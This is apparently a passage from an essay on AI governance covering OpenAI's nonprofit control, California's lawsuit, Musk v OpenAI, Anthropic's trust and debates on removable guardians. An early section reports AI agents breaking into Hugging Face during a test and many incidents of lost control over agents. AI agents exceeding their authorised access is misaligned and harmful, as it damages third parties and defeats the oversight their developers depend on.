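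But the committee appears to lack the means to find problems on its own. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they told the safety committee. A veto over releases would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running on unreleased models. To prevent it, the committee would have needed to know what was happening in the tests and use its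 broader authority over how OpenAI develops models.

Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. It uses unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary companies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27.

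Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. If Bonta wins, a judge could order changes that the Foundation's directors had not made themselves. But any penalties the Foundation paid would come out of charitable money.

### Musk v OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor. He sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and sued Microsoft for helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026).

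To sue as a donor, Musk had to show that his gifts came with conditions that created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the gifts had no conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". Musk had also tried to bring in Bonta, whose standing was not in doubt. Bonta asked to be dismissed from the case, arguing partly that the Constitution protects states from such suits (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). That year he was also negotiating with OpenAI over its restructuring.

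The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune (2026), the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

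Musk had three years to sue. Daily Journal reports that he dated the breach to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, on his account, OpenAI removed its profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit business in 2019. Such time limits are awkward for charities because a charity can move away from its purpose in several steps, and a donor who waits until the change is unmistakable may be too late to sue over the early ones.

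The case therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors or whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. In practice, the attorneys general are still the only people who can be confident that a court will hear them if they sue to enforce the charity's purpose.

### Did the lock hold?

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta said his negotiations secured concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Good evidence supports his view. In 2024, OpenAI's board wanted to end the charity's control, and it probably would have done so if it had needed only investors' consent. State officials made OpenAI preserve the charity's right to choose directors, accept a safety committee with a veto, and publish annual reports on its mission.

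Critics can answer that the charity lost rights OpenAI had once described as central to its purpose. The clearest example is its right to profits above the cap on investors' returns. Suppose investors' capped profits came to $1 trillion. If the business made $5 trillion over its lifetime, the old structure would have given the nonprofit the $4 trillion above the cap and about $20 billion from its 2 per cent stake. Under the new structure, its 26 per cent share would be worth $1.3 trillion, before counting the warrant or any dilution. If the business made only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $260 billion under the new structure, compared with about $20 billion under the old one.

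These figures are invented, because OpenAI has not published the terms of the caps, but they show what the charity exchanged. It is better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success and may be much worse off if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders thought AGI could make it. The charity therefore gave up the most in the case where OpenAI develops AGI, which is what its mission is about.

The officials also had their own interests. OpenAI's first commitment in California's memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the introduction praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. A state official can reasonably want these things, but they have little to do with humanity's interest in safe AI. Like Fisher in Pennsylvania, Bonta answers to the voters of one state. He also relied on information from OpenAI to judge whether the deal was fair, though he reserved the right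 to act if that information proved false.

On balance, the lock protected the charity's wealth and stated purpose better than its control over the company. Supervision led to a much better outcome than OpenAI's own plan, but that outcome was negotiated, and the same people can renegotiate it. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to give up control permanently.

A stock market listing could lead OpenAI and the attorneys general to renegotiate their 2025 agreement. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported in June that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, had taken the first step towards selling shares to the public but had not chosen a date. Fried told Gioino that if investors object to the structure, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not amended the company's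 charter, and Not For Private Gain was asking it to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after a listing.

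## Whether control over AI can be given up for good, and whether it should be

Someone who gives up control over an AI system for good needs three things to be true:

1. No lawful act by the giver and her allies restores the power she gave up.
2. Legal power over the company carries practical control over its models.
3. No third party takes that control from its new holders or hands it back to her.

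The conclusion follows if all three hold for as long as the transfer is meant to last. Lawyers can do a great deal about lawful acts, much less about practical control, and very little about governments.

### Lawful ways back

Whether anyone can satisfy the condition on lawful acts depends on who counts as an ally. If the founder's allies are only the people to whom she gave rights, such as a protector she appointed, a careful trust document can prevent most ways of regaining control. It can leave her no powers and no say over future trustees, and exclude the Delaware procedure that lets a living settlor rewrite the terms. But if an ally is anyone who agrees with her, no document can satisfy the condition, because independent trustees are free to decide that she was right and vote as she would have.

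A weaker condition is more realistic: the founder can't regain power without persuading people who are free to refuse her. Even this gets harder to guarantee over time. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that most of the trustees come under her influence, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it happens at least once in 50 years is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent.

The 2 per cent is invented, but a small annual risk adds up.

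Anthropic's arrangement arguably meets the weaker condition, because its founders would need employees or other shareholders to help them override the trustees. Anthropic's S-1 states only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove most directors. OpenAI's arrangement is more doubtful, because its two boards overlap, which leaves the attorneys general as the main people who are clearly free to refuse.

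### From votes to models

Trustees who want to stop a dangerous model must work through other people. They choose directors, the directors instruct executives, and the executives instruct engineers, who often run the model on another company's chips. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, unless the Foundation's safety committee intervenes. Trustees and safety committees can use their power only if they learn about a decision in time.

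The models themselves are also easy to copy. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker could steal weights. Unlike with a share, a founder who hands over a model's weights may still have a copy.

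Copying does the most damage to a promise that nobody will use a particular model. It matters less for control of a leading developer, because serving millions of users takes far more chips than most thieves could get, and a stolen model falls behind as the developer trains better ones.

Employees who leave an AI company take their know-how with them. Fried and Reiter (2026) suggest in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's directors may hesitate to stop a project because key engineers could take it to another firm or start their own. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most employee noncompete agreements. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two senior researchers who left OpenAI after November 2023, founded AI companies. Gioino notes that neither adopted a structure like OpenAI's.

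Employees who leave an AI company cannot lawfully take its chips, code or model weights, so a few departures may do little harm. A mass departure to a company with plenty of chips is far more serious, as OpenAI's directors found when most of the company's staff threatened to join Microsoft.

Suppliers and lenders have influence too, and one company can be both. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent on that equipment. According to Zinner, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026. Rijo explains that Broadcom makes the loans by accepting notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent, so Anthropic never receives cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. The interest compounds every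 quarter. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

Google's support is also limited. Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing, and Zinner reports that this halved the $20 billion Anthropic could still request from it. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding in the public copy of the contract, so outsiders cannot work out how long the company could fund a delay.

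None of this lets a supplier order Anthropic to release a model, and a lender that wants to be repaid has a reason not to ruin the borrower. But the trustees' directors would have to weigh every month of delay against these debts. The condition on practical control is therefore only partly met. Trustees can probably stop their own company from releasing a model if they hear about it early and the company can afford to wait, but they can't guarantee that nobody else will run a copy or build something similar.

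### What a government can do

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The department did not need to touch the trust, its share or the board, so who had elected Anthropic's directors made no difference to those models for 19 days. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

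The Commerce Department controlled the use of the models for a while but did not change the company's ownership. A legislature might go further and rewrite the founding documents. The classic American case is *Dartmouth College v Woodward* (1819). A royal charter of 1769 had given the college 12 trustees, who filled their own vacancies. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature raised the number to 21, let the governor and his council choose the new trustees, and created a board of overseers with a veto over important decisions. A founder who enlarges a company's board from seven seats to nine and fills the new seats uses the same method.

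The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had sided with the state. The US Supreme Court ruled for them. Chief Justice Marshall held that the college was a private charity and its charter a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. The donors were dead and had kept no interest in their gifts, but Marshall reasoned that the college stood in their place, distributing their money as they would have done "had they been immortal".

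*Dartmouth* gives modern companies much less protection than it gave the college. Justice Story pointed out in the same case that a legislature granting a charter could reserve the power to change it, and states began doing so. Section 394 of Delaware's corporation statute makes the statute and its later amendments part of every Delaware company's charter. Delaware's legislature can therefore change many of the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on.

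A trust agreement is a private document, so a state has no such reserved power over it. But courts have also relaxed the rule on contracts. In *Sveen v Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that removed a former wife as the beneficiary of her ex-husband's life insurance policy, even though he had named her before the law existed. The Constitution's Contracts Clause also binds only the states, not Congress.

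A state can also leave a protected institution in place and ban what it does. Mississippi gave a lottery company a 25-year charter, then outlawed lotteries. In *Stone v Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. By the same reasoning, a state could leave an AI company's trustees in office and ban the models they supervise.

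The U.S. Constitution requires compensation when a government takes private property for public use, which could deter a government from seizing a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The deterrent might be weak if the government took only Anthropic's Class T share. That share has no claim on the company's value, so a court might award very little for it.

No private document can rule out these actions, or a future government's decision to give the founder her power back. A founder can promise only that she herself has no way to regain control. That may be for the best, because if she could put powerful AI outside the control of every legislature, she would give her trustees a power that voters could not check.

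### A benefactor who can change her mind

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a good reason for wanting the founder's exit to be permanent. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that someone else can use at will. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. The slave therefore has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour.

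Pettit also counts some refusals to help as interference, such as when a pharmacist refuses without good reason to sell someone an urgently needed medicine. Suppose the founder's company gives clinics in a poor country an AI model for diagnosing disease. If she can withdraw it at will, the health minister may hesitate to criticise her or regulate her company, even if she never threatens anyone. An irrevocable transfer to independent trustees would end the clinics' dependence on her.

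The clinics would then depend on the trustees. If the trust is a purpose trust, the clinics are not beneficiaries and normally can't sue when the trustees withdraw the model. The trustees must use their power for the trust's purpose, a duty the founder did not have. But if only the company or the founder's friend can enforce that duty, the clinics have no more control than before, though the trustees would probably be milder masters than the founder. Pettit's remedy for domination is to give the people affected ways to contest decisions, which an irrevocability clause does not do.

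Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, think freedom depends on how likely interference is, not merely on whether someone could interfere. On their view, the clinics gain a good deal from trustees who own no shares and have no quarrel with the minister. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues that nobody could meet Pettit's standard, because enough people acting together could always dominate anyone else.

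Given these objections, it is unreasonable to demand a trust that nobody could abuse. There is still a strong case for letting the clinics complain to someone with power over the trustees, since that would make abuse less likely.

### Objections to binding the future

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked perpetual foundations in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He argued that founders overrate their foresight, and that the people who run a foundation do not inherit its founder's zeal. Even a useful foundation can become useless as society's needs change. Foundations also pile up, and Turgot compared them to tombs. If everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, people would have had to knock the tombs down to find land to farm. He concluded that governments may redirect old foundations or abolish them.

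John Stuart Mill made a more moderate case in *Corporation and Church Property* (1833). He accepted that a founder's wishes should govern an endowment for about as long as a sensible person can foresee. After that, he thought, following them turns what a dead man wanted on one day into a rule for centuries. He would let the state put the money to better use, provided it treated the people currently living on the endowment fairly.

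Their objection is stronger for AI, because nobody can foresee its development far ahead. A founder who in 2020 forbade her trustees to release any model above a certain size would have chosen a poor measure of danger, since later models did much more with the same number of weights. Trustees bound by her rule might block harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

However, Turgot and Mill were objecting to terms that nobody can change. A founder can give up control permanently and still let other people revise the terms. For example, she might let an independent body update the trust's purpose every ten years, as long as no change restores any power to her. Some restrictions also protect later generations' choices. If trustees delay a model that could do irreversible harm, later generations can still release it. Mill defended endowments in a later essay, *Endowments* (1869), partly because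 they can support ideas and experiments that the majority would not pay for.

The objection remains strong where courts will revise a purpose only when it becomes unlawful or useless, as under Delaware's default rule, because a purpose can be unwise for decades without being either.

### The case for removable guardians

Fried and Reiter worry about "self-appointed mission guardians", who now hold the power, choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. The guardians may owe legal duties, but nobody else can replace them, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".

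They find only three companies where investors and guardians of this kind conflict sharply: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch are controlled for a mission but have no profit-seeking investors to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have investors, but the school and the foundation behind them need the companies' profits to fund their good works, so guardians and investors mostly want the same thing. For the same reason, the good record of Denmark's foundation-owned firms is limited evidence about OpenAI.

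Critics usually argue that such guardians will do too little. A company can tie a manager's bonus to profit, but it has no similar measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot reward guardians for pursuing the mission. Founders, investors and employees who own shares also press them to put profit first.

Fried and Reiter accept this criticism and add that guardians may do too much. Because nobody can remove them and they have no money at stake, they may take drastic steps that hurt investors and set back the mission, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their examples are Ben & Jerry's attempted boycott, which led to permanent sales in the territory it targeted, and OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, which nearly destroyed the business and left it with fewer people who cared about safety.

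Their solution, which they call a "kill switch", is to let a large supermajority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's 2023 design did. Guardians can still push the company towards its mission, but only within limits, because they know they could be removed if they go too far. In the interview with Gioino, Fried said that if investors strongly oppose a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off".

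Fried and Reiter give two further reasons for expecting less trouble at Anthropic. The trust's purpose includes investors' interests, so its trustees never have to ignore profit, as OpenAI's directors must on safety questions. The trust's directors also had less power than a normal majority. Under the charter in force that spring, certain decisions could need either the consent of the director chosen by preferred shareholders or the votes of 61 per cent of the board, and four directors out of seven make up only 57 per cent. Loops found that a later version of the charter dropped this rule, although a private agreement with investors may have kept something like it.

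Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes it more likely that guardians will do too little. They add that guardians at only one or two companies may achieve little for society, because unguarded rivals will take the profitable work they refuse. They say they do not know whether it is good for society that investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians. They are more confident that the risk to investors grows over time. Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked quietly for two decades, until new people faced an issue that nobody had expected when it was made in 2000.

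### Would removable guardians yield when it matters?

There are only two failures to study, so any conclusion depends heavily on why they happened. Fried and Reiter blame the guardians' freedom from investors, but it is just as reasonable to conclude that the guardians had too little power to carry out their decisions. In both cases they lost because someone else had more practical power. Unilever could grant the Israeli rights without their agreement, and OpenAI's employees could leave.

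It's also unclear whether removable guardians would have served either mission better. Removable directors would probably have let the Israeli sales continue at Ben & Jerry's and kept Altman at OpenAI. Investors would have been much better off, but the results on the questions the guardians cared about would have been close to what happened. The clearest loss to the mission at OpenAI was the departure of researchers and directors who cared about safety, and some of the researchers might have left eventually even without the crisis.

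The main objection to Fried and Reiter is that guardians whom investors can remove will give in exactly when they need to resist to protect the mission. Investors seldom object to cheap precautions, so guardians matter most when safety is expensive. Fried and Reiter answer that investors would be unlikely to remove guardians when humanity is really at risk, because investors have to live in the same world and would fear public criticism and government intervention.

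That answer works for a danger that everyone can see. It is weaker when experts disagree, or when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a year's delay would cost a company's shareholders $100 billion, and releasing a model now carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $200 billion, so the delay is worth it for the world. If the shareholders would bear 5 per cent of the damage, their expected loss from a release is only $10 billion, and they would want the guardians gone. (The figures are invented. Shareholders who own a little of everything through large funds would bear more of the damage and might be more patient.)

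Guardians need to be removable because they can be foolish or corrupt. But Fried and Reiter's evidence does not show that investors should have the power to remove them. A court or an independent body could remove guardians for serious misconduct or incompetence, but not merely for costing anyone money. Investors would have less protection under this arrangement, so they might demand better terms before investing.

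### Designs between revocable and permanent

Anthropic's original design used a rising threshold for overriding the trustees. Morley and colleagues explain that this was because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. If the threshold rises from 67 to 85 per cent of votes, the share needed to block an override falls from just over 33 per cent to just over 15 per cent.

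Mill's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because a founder's instructions become less reliable over time. A trust can address both concerns by gradually making it harder to remove trustees for disagreeing with investors and easier to update the purpose they serve. But if dangerous models arrive earlier than the designers expected, the threshold for removing trustees will still be low when they most need protection.

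Delay is a simpler safeguard. If shareholders vote to remove the trustees, the removal could take effect a year later. Until then, the trustees would keep all their powers and could explain publicly what they were trying to stop. Investors who voted in anger would have time to reconsider, though those who thought the trustees were reckless would have to put up with them for another year. A delay does not help against employees, who can leave immediately.

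A warning period must be long enough for trustees to act. Fried and Reiter report that Anthropic's charter, as it stood before the listing, gave the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. Trustees could hardly hire advisers in that time, let alone replace directors. Too much delay also has drawbacks, as Anthropic's planned staggered terms for directors show. According to KSL's Reuters report, large American companies have mostly abandoned such terms because annual elections make boards more responsive to shareholders.

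A split veto requires several groups to agree before anyone can remove the guardians or change their powers. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required this kind of agreement to convert the trust's share. The protection is strongest when the groups want different things. Investors and employees who own shares may both want a profitable release, so requiring both to agree adds less protection than it seems to. Adding a body with no financial interest, such as a panel appointed by several universities, would be a better check, but it might also block a change that everyone else could see was necessary.

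Under all three designs, outsiders can only watch. Giving them standing to sue would answer Pettit's objection more directly, but American law currently offers very little of it. As Fried and Reiter note, the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people its public purpose is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance that purpose against profit, and at an unlisted company they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares.

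A stock market listing lowers this barrier. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, shareholders of a listed company can sue if they together own 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which a few charities could buy together. They would probably still lose, because the directors win if they were informed and had no personal interest, and if any person of sound judgement could have approved their decision. The shares would also give the charities no right to sue the trustees, only the company's directors.

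A trust document could also let a short list of independent organisations ask a court to make the trustees explain a decision, to enforce the purpose, or to replace an enforcer who does nothing. The founder should have no say over who is on the list. Companies would reasonably fear lawsuits from campaigners and rivals, so the document could require several organisations to act together and deny them any financial reward. The list could include the clinics that depend on the founder's AI model. They still couldn't run the trust, but the trustees would have to answer to them in court.
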